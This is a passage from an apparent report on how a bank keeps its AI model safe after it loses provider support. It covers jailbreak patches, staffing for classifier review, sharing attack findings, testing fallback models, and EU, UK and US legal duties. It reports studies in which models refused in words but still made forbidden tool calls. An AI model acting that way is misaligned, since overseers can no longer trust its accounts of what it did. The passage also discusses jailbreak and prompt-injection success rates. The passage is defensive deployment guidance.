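| Qwen, 1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
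| Llama, 8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen, 27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

All four groups became better at resisting misuse and worse at accepting harmless requests, and the larger models gained little or nothing overall. The small Llama models' score for resisting harmful requests rose from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original model's 55.8, but they still complied with about 41% of the harmful test prompts. Three of the eight models' average scores across the four areas fell by 1.1 to 2.0 points.

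These numbers are also rough. Three language models graded the answers, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. In some groups, relying on a single grader turned the safety gain into a loss. The test prompts came from the same collections as the prompts used to calculate v, and Han and Takahashi didn't test attackers who adapt to the patch.

More importantly for a deployer, the patch contains no information about jailbreaks invented after the cutoff. It would mainly help a bank whose own fine-tuning had weakened its copy, and the bank would need the original model to calculate v. Han and Takahashi advise deployers to measure the model's behaviour before and after patching. They accept an unmeasured patch only for low-stakes uses or as a stopgap until an audit.

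Without the weights, the bank can't apply this kind of patch, train the model to refuse new kinds of request, or attach a probe to its internal activity. It therefore can't do any of these with a hosted model, even if a cloud partner keeps the model running. The same limits may apply to a copy on the bank's isolated machines if the weights are encrypted or the licence forbids changes. The bank can still put classifiers around the model, change the instructions it gives the model and remove the model's tools, since none of these requires access to the weights.

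### How many people the review needs

Suppose the bank's assistant receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will produce about 5,090 flags, of which only 90, or about one in 57, will be for harmful requests.

At one minute each, the flags take 85 hours to review. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful reading in a shift, the bank needs 15 reviewers every day, or 21 full-time staff to cover a seven-day week, before allowing for holidays. If each flag takes three minutes, the bank needs about three times as many.

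| Arrangement | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Share that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basic example | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 85 |
| The same, with a tenth of the traffic | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 8 |
| A second check that removes 90% of false flags and 10% of real ones | 81 | 500 | 14% | 10 |
| Iris at its 5% setting | 79 | 50,000 | 0.2% | 835 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because Ovalle and colleagues deliberately included borderline items among their safe ones, and most questions about card charges look nothing like an attack. But the bank shouldn't plan for a 0.5% false-flag rate until it has measured a rate that low. The second check may also help less than the table suggests if both classifiers make the same mistakes.

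Reducing traffic saves a lot of work, which is another reason to restrict the assistant early. The bank can also have the classifier block flagged requests immediately and use its reviewers to look for repeat attackers and new tricks. The classifier would then block about 5,000 innocent requests a day, so those customers need a quick way to reach a person.

Reviewers should start with accounts that have several flags. If each customer sent three requests a day and false flags occurred at random, almost nobody would have all three falsely flagged. In practice some people will, such as a customer describing a scam at length, but reviewers would still find persistent attackers much sooner than by reading flags in order. An attacker who uses many accounts would be harder to spot.

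The classifier also misses ten harmful requests a day, and these are very hard to find by sampling. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged requests every day, they would find one about once every 100 days. The bank will learn more by sending its own test attacks through the system and counting how many get past.

### Learning about attacks on other customers

The bank can learn about attacks on other companies by sharing findings with other banks, but not by hiring more reviewers. Suppose each of ten banks has a 10% chance of noticing a new attack within a week. If their chances are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one notices. Together, the banks could also collect the 30 examples that Sangfor uses for retraining much faster than any one of them could alone.

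The leading developers already have an arrangement of this kind. Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the group's *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *Progress Update* describes a focus on threats to public safety and security, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so ordinary bank fraud may not qualify. Because the agreement is between developers, a bank benefits only when its provider turns a warning into an update, which no longer happens after a cutoff.

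Deployers could take part in a newer scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), if it goes ahead. The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft of the scheme in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. SAFE would analyse incidents and near misses, warn the organisations affected and perhaps publish reusable tests and detection rules. The bank's engineers could run such tests on a frozen copy and add the rules to their own checks without help from the provider.

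The draft would not replace everything a provider does. It covers cyber incidents involving AI agents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), so a jailbreak of a chatbot without tools might fall outside it. Companies would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Those deadlines are useful for learning from failures but too slow to stop an attack that is already spreading. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists Capital One and Visa among the members but says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Without them, the exchange would lack some of the best evidence about attacks across many customers.

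The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that a system combining them can end up doing none of them well. After a cutoff, the bank needs fast sharing between defenders. US government efforts so far have had somewhat different aims. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. In November a US task force discussed how to encourage banks and others to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The 2015 law that gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats was then close to expiring, which could make their lawyers more cautious.

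Banks that use the same model could also arrange to share detection rules and retrained classifiers widely, but limit working jailbreaks to a few named people at each bank. A leaked jailbreak would do more damage than usual, because every member might be running the same frozen copy and none could get the provider to fix it. The banks would also need to remove customers' details from the examples, check for false reports, and pay a few engineers to turn the reports into updates. They should agree on these terms before a cutoff, because their lawyers are unlikely to settle them in the first week after it.

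## Moving to another model without losing protection

Local review and shared warnings slow the loss of protection, but the bank will eventually have to replace a frozen copy with a fallback model. If the bank has lost the service too, it will need the fallback within hours. The quickest way to switch is to give the new model the old one's instructions and connect it to the same tools. The assistant will probably answer ordinary questions much as before, but it may be far less safe.

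### What changes with the model

The bank's engineers wrote their instructions to suit the old model's behavior. If it refused too many harmless requests, they told it to refuse less often. A new model may not have that problem, and the same instruction may lead it to do something harmful.

Moving safety instructions from one model to another seems to have weakened protection in an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2026), reported in *Enmo Safety*. They had a program rewrite the instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and keep only the changes that passed tests for harm and needless refusals. Haiku refused many harmless tasks involving tools, and both changes that passed told it to refuse less. They then gave the instructions to GPT-5.3-Codex, which hadn't been refusing any of the harmless requests. It complied with 1.3% of harmful requests without the instructions and 10.7% with them. There were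 only 150 test items, so the overall rise in unsafe behaviour could be chance, but harm rose in every set of harmful requests.

Instructions that do help may help one model much more than another. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools that could reach sensitive data and asked them to misuse the tools, often with a jailbreak. They then added a short paragraph telling each model to check that an action was authorised. The table shows how often each model avoided every forbidden tool call:

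| Model | Without the paragraph | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% |

Claude did well without the paragraph mainly because it used no tools in 74% of runs. When the models did use tools, each of the six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Even with the added paragraph, the models refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway 219 times, and a bank that tests only what its assistant writes would count those as successes.

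Even an instruction about tone can make some models less safe. Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, told six models to strongly validate the user's feelings. Safety scores dropped sharply for Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, while Claude and MiniMax stayed about as safe as before. A bank that has used a very warm prompt safely for years with one model could find that the same prompt makes its next model less safe.

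The software around a model also affects how often it gives harmful answers. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), automated attacks on GPT-5.5 got harmful answers 2% of the time, but 60% of the time when the model ran inside either of two chemistry agents. The bank therefore has to test the fallback model with its own instructions, classifiers and tools attached. It should also reset the thresholds of any classifier that checks answers, because the new model will word its answers differently.

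Ordinary instructions can transfer well between models. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened prompts prepared with one Gemma model averaged 96.7% for following the task's constraints on five other models. Good transfer may give engineers false confidence, because an assistant that still formats its answers correctly may no longer refuse some requests it refused before.

Protections that don't depend on the model's judgement are easier to keep. When Cartagena and Teixeira used ordinary software to block forbidden calls, all six models leaked less personal data, although they attempted the calls about as often as before. Khan and colleagues marked text from outside sources as data that the model shouldn't obey, and in their largest comparison this stopped every planted instruction on all six models. Khan's team ran each test only once, and attackers may find ways around the marking,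 so the bank should still limit what the assistant can do.

### Measured changes in safety

Switching providers can greatly change how often attacks succeed. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried the same attacks on the services that developers use to build products. They got the full harmful content in 62% of runs on both OpenAI's and Google's services, and in 2% on Anthropic's, where they tested Claude Haiku. The rate was 38% on ChatGPT's public app, but it was running different models from OpenAI's developer service. Testing a provider's public app is therefore a poor way to judge the service the bank would buy.

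Safety can also change when you move between models from the same provider. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 hostile prompts to two generations of four model families and had people rate the answers. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study centred on the mental-health product Ash, compared three versions of GPT-5 on questions about suicide and self-harm.

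| Change of model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, self-harm questions | 12% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, self-harm questions | 44% | 29% |

The first four rows come from Ford and colleagues. Their main text gives lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models than the appendix figures used here, so the size of those two increases is uncertain. The researchers also used different raters for the older and newer models. Still, the Center for Countering Digital Hate also found more harmful answers from the newer model, with 63 out of 120 from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o, as reported by Futurism.

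Some of these increases may be a side effect of making models more useful. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often in Ford and colleagues' tests. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that Google deliberately reduced needless refusals, which can worsen automated safety scores. Google's reviewers found that nearly all of the apparent safety losses were false alarms or not egregious. The bank should also read the failed answers before it rejects a model over a score.

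Test results also go out of date. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) examined whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. The available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro changed twice during the study, and on some violent topics the last version made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. If the bank tested its fallback in January, it needs to check in June that it would still get the same version.

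General tests can miss the failures that matter most to a particular deployer. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the user's own device, compared two open-weight models using three different prompts. Gemma 3n gave 4, 11 and 15 answers that would have harmed a patient, and Gemma 4 gave 0, 1 and 0. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. A widely used health benchmark didn't show the difference between the models.

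### Behavioural contracts and adoption gates

Chishti and colleagues advise deployers to group their tests by risk and block any update that fails. They call the list of measurable rules behind the tests a "production contract". An adoption gate checks each group's results against the contract, so a good average can't hide a failure in one group. In their coding assistant example, over 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must be valid, and no security violations are allowed.

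They tried this only on a small scale, running their 25 prompts by hand through Claude's web interface and choosing the thresholds by intuition. They didn't compare different providers' models or put an automatic gate in front of a live product. Their results show that grouped tests can catch problems that an average hides, but provide little evidence about how well a gate would protect the bank's customers.

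Khan and colleagues ran an automatic gate, but for changes to instructions rather than to models. It stopped nine of eleven proposed changes, including two that would have increased measured harm. In a later round, the gate rejected a version because Haiku gave one more unsafe answer, but that version had the best results of any on GPT-5.3-Codex in fresh tests. A gate based on a few dozen tests will sometimes reject a good model and accept a bad one.

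The bank's contract might begin like this, with thresholds that its managers would need to set for themselves:

| Risk | Required behaviour | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Never attempts a payment the customer hasn't confirmed | No failures in 3,000 tests |
| Privacy | Never reveals another customer's details | No failures in 3,000 tests |
| Known jailbreaks | Blocks the attacks in the bank's collection | At least 98%, and no worse than the current system |
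| Scam victims | Helps customers who describe a scam | At least 97% get useful help |
| Fees | States current charges correctly | At least 99% |

The bank should run these tests on its current model first, because that model may fail some of them. It should then run them on the complete fallback system, using a copy of the payments system that can't move real money. A blocked attempt to make an unconfirmed payment still counts as a failure, because the payment could have gone through if someone had misconfigured the software.

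An average score can also hide changes that cancel out. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, suggests measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are what the old and new systems do with request x, such as answer, refuse or pass it to a person. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, the new system refuses 30 that the old one answered and answers 10 that the old one refused. D is then 4%, but the refusal rate rises by only two percentage points. The bank's staff should read all 40 cases, starting with the 10 new answers. D doesn't detect an answer that has become wrong, so the bank still needs its tests for correct fees.

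*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers six model changes and six benchmarks. Average accuracy could rise while individual answers got worse, and no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which ones.

If the fallback fails a gate, engineers will adjust its instructions and try again, which can take a lot of work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how prompts at Tursio, a software company, grew from a few lines to a page as its engineers moved to newer models. After every adjustment, the bank should repeat the old tests and add new ones, since engineers can easily tune a prompt to tests they have already seen. Small deployers can run such tests too. In a forum post, *Gemini Flash 2.5 preview not following instructions*, the developer of a voice-based maths tutor wrote that a preview model failed about 20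 of some 50 tests, while the version in use failed about 10.

Once the fallback passes, the bank can send it 1% of real traffic. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, the fallback would get 10,000 requests a day, but only about one would be harmful. A small release can therefore help the bank find confusing answers and needless refusals, but the bank will learn almost nothing about how well the fallback resists attack.

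The bank also needs a fallback if the new model fails. Before a cutoff, this can be the old model, stored with its exact instructions, thresholds and tool permissions. After a cutoff, the old model may be gone or too risky to use, so the fallback has to be a restricted assistant that can't make payments, or the bank's phone staff.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence:

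p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A clean result on a small test is weak evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a public set of 313 harmful prompts. A model that fails once in a thousand requests would pass the whole set 73% of the time. One failure in 300 requests, instead of none, raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

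The bank needs a separate sample for each risk, because 3,000 clean answers about card fees don't test how the model handles payments. It should also account for setting several limits at once. To be 95% confident that all six limits hold, it can divide the 5% chance of error by six. For a 1% limit, the exact formula in *RubricWorld* (2026), n ≥ log α / log(1 − p), where α is the allowed chance of error, then requires 477 clean tests per risk instead of 299.

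Tests must also be independent and resemble real use. Ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten tests, and running 100 prompts three times each doesn't count as 300. Repeating prompts is still worthwhile. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging one small Llama model on a single run per prompt gave the wrong verdict for about 7.5% of prompts, and it recommends at least three runs per prompt.

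Very rare failures are impractical to test for. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that about three billion clean runs are needed to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion. At a million requests a day, even a 0.1% failure rate could mean 1,000 bad answers daily. It is better for the payments system itself to require the customer's confirmation, because engineers can check that software directly.

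None of these limits applies to attackers who adapt. The formula assumes that future requests resemble the tests, but an attacker looks for requests that don't. Even at a 1% failure rate, someone who made 300 independent random attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a real attacker also learns from each refusal. The bank should therefore hire people to attack the fallback for a fixed number of hours and record how long they take to break it, as AISI does. If they break it in ten minutes, the bank should not connect the model to payments, however many prepared questions it answered safely.

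### Fallbacks that fail together

A second supplier adds little protection if one event can cut off both. Suppose, for illustration, that each has about a 5% chance of a cutoff in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is about 0.25%. If 2 of those 5 percentage points come from the risk of a government order that would hit both suppliers, the chance of losing both is about 2.1%, more than eight times as high.

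The bank can check its inventory for anything that both assistants depend on. They may share a government or cloud company, or use the same underlying model under different product names. A failure in the bank's own login system or payment tool could also take down both. An older model from the same provider helped customers when Fable 5 went offline, but it would not help if that provider went bankrupt.

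Models can also share weaknesses. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that leading models share much of their training data, so the failures of two different models are only partly independent. If a new jailbreak forces the bank off its main model, its engineers should try that jailbreak on the fallback before switching. The same test is needed if both models depend on one safety classifier.

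### A second provider or a local model

| | Second hosted provider | Local open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can be close to the lost model | Usually some months behind the best closed models |
| Safeguards | Provider updates and monitors them | Bank has to run and update its own |
| Cost | Low until the bank needs it, apart from testing | Computers and staff, even when idle if it must start quickly |
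| Government order | Exposed, especially under the same government | Copy can keep running unless the order forbids its use |
| Insolvency | Exposed to the second provider's finances | Developer's failure doesn't stop the copy, but a rented server could go offline |
| Contract dispute | Exposed | Little exposure beyond the model's licence and any hosting contract |

A local model can look as safe as a hosted one on fixed tests. Khan and colleagues found that, without added safety instructions, 4.0% of attacks caused unsafe behaviour in the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash, the same rate as in the hosted Claude Haiku 4.5. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B was worse, at 10.2%, but adding their safety instructions cut this to 3.6%. They didn't help GLM. Persistent attackers are a bigger concern, because AISI has found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

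For most deployers, a second hosted provider is a better first choice because its staff will keep looking for new attacks. If possible, the bank should choose one under a different government and on a different cloud than its current provider. It could also keep a small open-weight model ready for questions that need no tools. If that model fits on one chip, computing would cost about $26,000 a year at the earlier assumed price of $3 an hour, before staff and classifiers. Customers would get a less capable assistant, but the bank would be unlikely to lose all three models in one event.

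### Running a cutoff drill

A drill should cover both kinds of loss. To practise losing the service, an engineer blocks the provider's addresses in a full copy of the system, without warning the team on duty. The team has to notice, choose the fallback, run the gates and bring the assistant back with payments turned off. Someone records how long each step takes, then replays a busy day's traffic to see whether the fallback can handle it. Blocking every address may also reveal a classifier or search tool that nobody knew depended on the provider.

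The team needs a different drill for losing only the updates, because nothing visibly breaks. A manager gives the team a mock letter announcing that support ended yesterday. The team must work out which safeguards no longer receive updates, decide whether to keep using the assistant, restrict it or stop it, and block a jailbreak that the organiser has kept out of the test collection. The bank could run both drills twice a year, and again whenever it changes its main model or gives the assistant a new tool.

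Some problems are visible on paper before anyone runs a drill:

- The plan names a fallback model but not a version, or names a version that its host has retired.
- The bank has an account with the second provider, but its usage limit covers only a small trial.
- The last test results are from before the assistant could make payments.
- The tests are stored on the lost provider's platform, or need its model to grade the answers.
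- Only one manager can approve the switch, and nobody can reach them on a Friday evening.
- The plan's answer to a bad result is to return to the model that the bank has just lost.

Grading is easy to overlook. Many deployers use a language model to mark their tests, and a replacement grader may mark differently. Khan and colleagues had to correct their grader after it marked a model as obeying a planted instruction that the model had only summarized. The bank should keep a few hundred answers marked by people, so that it can check a new grader before using it to test a new model.

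## Legal duties that continue after a cutoff

While the bank tests a fallback, its old model may still be making decisions about people, and someone is legally responsible for those decisions. EU law generally requires the supplier of an AI system to repair it, and the organisation using the system to monitor it for danger and stop using it if necessary. If the supplier becomes insolvent, the bank still has those duties, but nobody automatically takes over the repairs.

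The bank's customer assistant is a fairly easy case because the strictest parts of the EU's AI Act cover only "high-risk" uses, which include judging whether a person is creditworthy but not explaining card charges. Suppose the bank also screens people's loan applications with a model on its own machines, and the model's provider becomes insolvent in spring 2028, leaving the bank with a frozen copy.

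### Who counts as the provider in law

Under the AI Act, the provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. This "legal provider" may not be the company that made the model. If the bank bought a finished loan-screening system, the seller is the legal provider and the bank is a deployer. The bank is the legal provider if it licensed a general-purpose model and built the screening system itself.

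*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a licensed general-purpose AI system to build a tool for filtering job applicants. Giving the system this high-risk purpose makes the company the legal provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not changed the underlying model.

A bank that built its own system on another company's model keeps a provider's legal duties after that company fails, although it may no longer be able to carry them out. The bank's lawyers should settle before a cutoff whether it is legally a provider, since its engineers may think of it as an ordinary customer.

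### Duties under the AI Act

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the legal provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. If the system doesn't meet the Act's requirements, *Article 20* requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform deployers.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. A bank that deploys an AI system must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to banks, but the article doesn't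 extend this option to the duty to suspend use.

The bank must also report serious incidents, normally to the provider first. If it can't reach the provider, the provider's own reporting rules apply to the bank, with the necessary changes. Those rules generally allow 15 days to report and also require an investigation and corrective action. It is unclear how much of this passes to a deployer. A bank that can't alter the system may have no corrective action except switching it off.

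Before first using the system, the bank must assess how it could affect applicants' fundamental rights. Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the bank to update this assessment when its contents go out of date. The assessment covers the risks to applicants and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, so the bank would probably need to update it when the provider's support ends.

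### Later dates and an exemption for older systems

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A frozen copy easily meets this condition, so if the bank started using its loan system in 2026 and never changed it much, the system could stay exempt indefinitely. Replacing its model with a safer one might end the exemption, which gives the bank a legal reason to leave an ageing system alone when it most needs work.

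### When a repair makes the bank the provider

If the bank bought a finished system, it might want to retrain the classifier itself after the cutoff. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its legal provider. Schnurr explains that a modification is substantial if the original safety assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. For credit scoring, the bank could do this without an outside body, but it would need technical documents that the insolvent provider may never have given it.

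It isn't clear whether retraining a classifier counts. Schnurr lists reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and changed safety thresholds among the changes that may alter a system's risks. He warns that a very broad reading would discourage companies from improving their systems, and thinks routine changes should usually fall outside the rule. Schnurr wrote the paper for a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading. His argument is still good, especially after a cutoff, because a bank afraid of becoming the legal provider may leave a known jailbreak unfixed.

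However, small changes can add up. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial one. This would suit a bank that retrains its classifier every few weeks, because it could fix each jailbreak promptly and review the combined effect later.

The bank can reduce the uncertainty while the provider is still in business. Changes planned for in the original assessment don't count as substantial, so the bank can ask the provider to include classifier retraining and a permitted range of thresholds in that assessment. It should also ask the provider to specify that the bank may make those changes itself if support ends, although regulators haven't yet confirmed that this would work.

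*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that some changes to a general-purpose model's weights are too small to make the company that modifies it the new model's provider. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who must ensure that such changes comply. Responsibility would probably be unsettled for a patch like the one Han and Takahashi tested, which strengthens a model's caution without retraining it.

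### The new handover duty

The 2026 amendments require the original legal provider to give a company that replaces it in that role enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Authorities can fine the original provider for refusing.

This duty would be very useful to the bank, but it begins when somebody else becomes the legal provider, not when support ends. A bank that remains a deployer has no claim to the documents under this rule. Even if the bank becomes the provider to get them, the insolvent company may have nobody left who can find them, and a fine is little threat to a company that can't pay its existing debts.

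A provider can also avoid the duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers of general-purpose models have an obvious reason to include this ban in their standard terms. A separate rule requires the legal provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, including the AI model, to agree in writing on what information, access and help the suppliers will give. Schnurr notes that this rule has no matching opt-out, so it is uncertain whether a model provider that forbids high-risk use would still owe some help.

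A bank that builds its own loan system would naturally deal with a cutoff in the written agreement. The Act doesn't require the agreement to cover a cutoff, so the bank has to ask for terms that do.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's support period

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring continued patches. It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. A manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people can be expected to use the product for less time. Most of its duties start on December 11, 2027, although manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. Products sold before December 2027 are largely exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

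A program that runs a model on the bank's own machines probably counts as software under this law. The weights less clearly count, because the law defines software in terms of computer code and weights are numbers. A hosted model sold as a separate online service, such as one the bank subscribes to directly, generally falls outside the law. Remote processing is covered only when it belongs to a product, was designed by or for the product's manufacturer, and is necessary for one of the product's functions. If a company sells a phone app and runs the model behind it, for example, the model could be covered.

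Even where the law applies, it may not cover every jailbreak. It doesn't mention jailbreaks or safety classifiers, and it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. An attack that makes the loan system reveal applicants' bank statements fits this definition well. A jailbreak that only gets a chatbot to write harmful text fits less clearly, because the attacker hasn't broken into anything.

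The support period also depends on the manufacturer staying in business. A manufacturer that is about to close must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. The warning would help the bank start its exit plan, but no other company has to take over the patching.

### What a bank supervisor would expect

Financial rules hold the bank responsible whatever happens to its supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 17, 2025, so the bank can't wait for the AI Act's later dates. For technology services that support critical or important functions, DORA requires an exit strategy that covers the supplier's failure or a decline in its service quality. The bank must identify alternatives, write a transition plan and test it. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its legal duties or harming service to customers.

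DORA also requires banks to assess the risks of "legacy" systems at least once a year. Its definition of these includes systems that a supplier no longer supports but a bank still uses, which describes a frozen copy almost exactly. Once a year is probably far too seldom for a frozen safety classifier, since the earlier estimates have the chance of a working bypass reaching 25% somewhere between two days and six weeks.

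The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, calls leaving a failed or insolvent supplier a "stressed exit". In its 2021 statement on outsourcing, the regulator expects banks to have documented plans for this whenever a supplier does important work for them. It doesn't require a particular method, but mentions escrow as one possible temporary measure.

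Neither DORA nor the UK statement mentions jailbreak fixes or classifier updates. A supervisor following them would ask for a tested plan, an alternative supplier and evidence that loan decisions can continue. The bank could present its frozen copy as a success because the loan system never stopped. It should therefore also show which safeguards no longer receive updates, what the latest attack tests found, who can switch the system off and when a replacement will take over, even though these rules don't specifically require that evidence.

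US banking agencies took a similar approach in their 2023 joint guidance on suppliers. The guidance advises banks to consider how long switching suppliers would take, who else could do the work, and what their contracts provide if a supplier becomes insolvent. It isn't binding law and puts no duties on the model's provider. A US bank would have a right to fixes only if its contract gave it one, though section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code may let it keep its copy of the model.

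### The loan system after the insolvency

The table shows the European bank's position in spring 2028, assuming its loan system came into use after December 2, 2027 and supports an important function.

| Duty | If the bank bought a finished system | If the bank built it on a licensed model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor performance over the system's life | Provider's duty, with nobody left to do it | Bank |
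| Correct or withdraw a faulty system | Provider's duty, with nobody left to do it | Bank, even if it can't change the model |
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | National rules decide what happens to them | Bank |
| Oversee the system and keep logs | Bank | Bank |
| Suspend use if applicants are at risk | Bank | Bank |
| Report serious incidents | Bank, directly to the authorities | Bank |
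| Update the assessment of applicants' rights | Bank | Bank, as the system's user |
| Maintain an exit plan and review legacy systems | Bank | Bank |
| Retrain the classifier against new jailbreaks | No explicit duty on anyone | No explicit duty, but possibly part of keeping the system secure |

The entries marked "nobody left" could change if another company buys the provider's business and continues the work. Otherwise, the provider may keep its duties for as long as it legally exists but have no engineers to perform them.

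The AI Act's rule for bankrupt providers covers only documents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, providers must keep technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years, and each EU country decides how it stays available if a provider goes bankrupt. The rule doesn't give the bank a right to see those documents, and it doesn't require anyone to preserve a working classifier or keep the staff who understood it.

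The last row of the table is the least certain. The Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, including inputs designed to make a model give wrong results. If a new jailbreak defeats the loan system, its legal provider may therefore have to fix it under the general duty to correct faults. But the Act sets no deadline for retraining a classifier and doesn't require a deployer to take over that work.

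If an applicant jailbreaks the model into approving a bad loan, the bank might not be obliged to suspend the system, because the bank loses money but the suspension rule concerns people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The bank would have much stronger grounds to think the rule applies if the same weakness exposed other applicants' records, or if a fault made the system reject people of one ethnic group. For ordinary fraud, the bank has to rely on its own judgement and its supervisor's when deciding whether to suspend the system.

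The law is more specific about some kinds of harmful content. The 2026 amendments banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since December 2, 2026, a provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material must have reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. The European Parliament and Council give refusal training, content classifiers and abuse detection as examples, and call for corrective measures when people get around the safeguards. But a deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such material, so it doesn't inherit the provider's duty to fix the safeguards.

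### Should the law require support or a handover?

The best argument for mandatory support is that the people at risk can't negotiate for it. A loan applicant, for example, didn't choose the bank's model and has no contract with its provider. Even the bank may lack the bargaining power to get classifier updates from a large provider, and it would struggle to check their quality. The Cyber Resilience Act already makes manufacturers support ordinary software, so requiring a similar support period for AI safeguards wouldn't be radical.

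The main objection is cost, especially for small providers. A provider that released two versions a year and had to support each for five years would eventually have ten to maintain. At Sangfor's rate of 15 new threats in two months, it would face 90 a year. Updating ten separate classifiers by hand for every threat, at 65 hours per update, would take 58,500 hours a year, or about 34 full-time staff. With Sangfor's automated system, which needs about two hours of human effort per update, one person could do it. Sharing a single classifier across all ten versions would reduce the work further.

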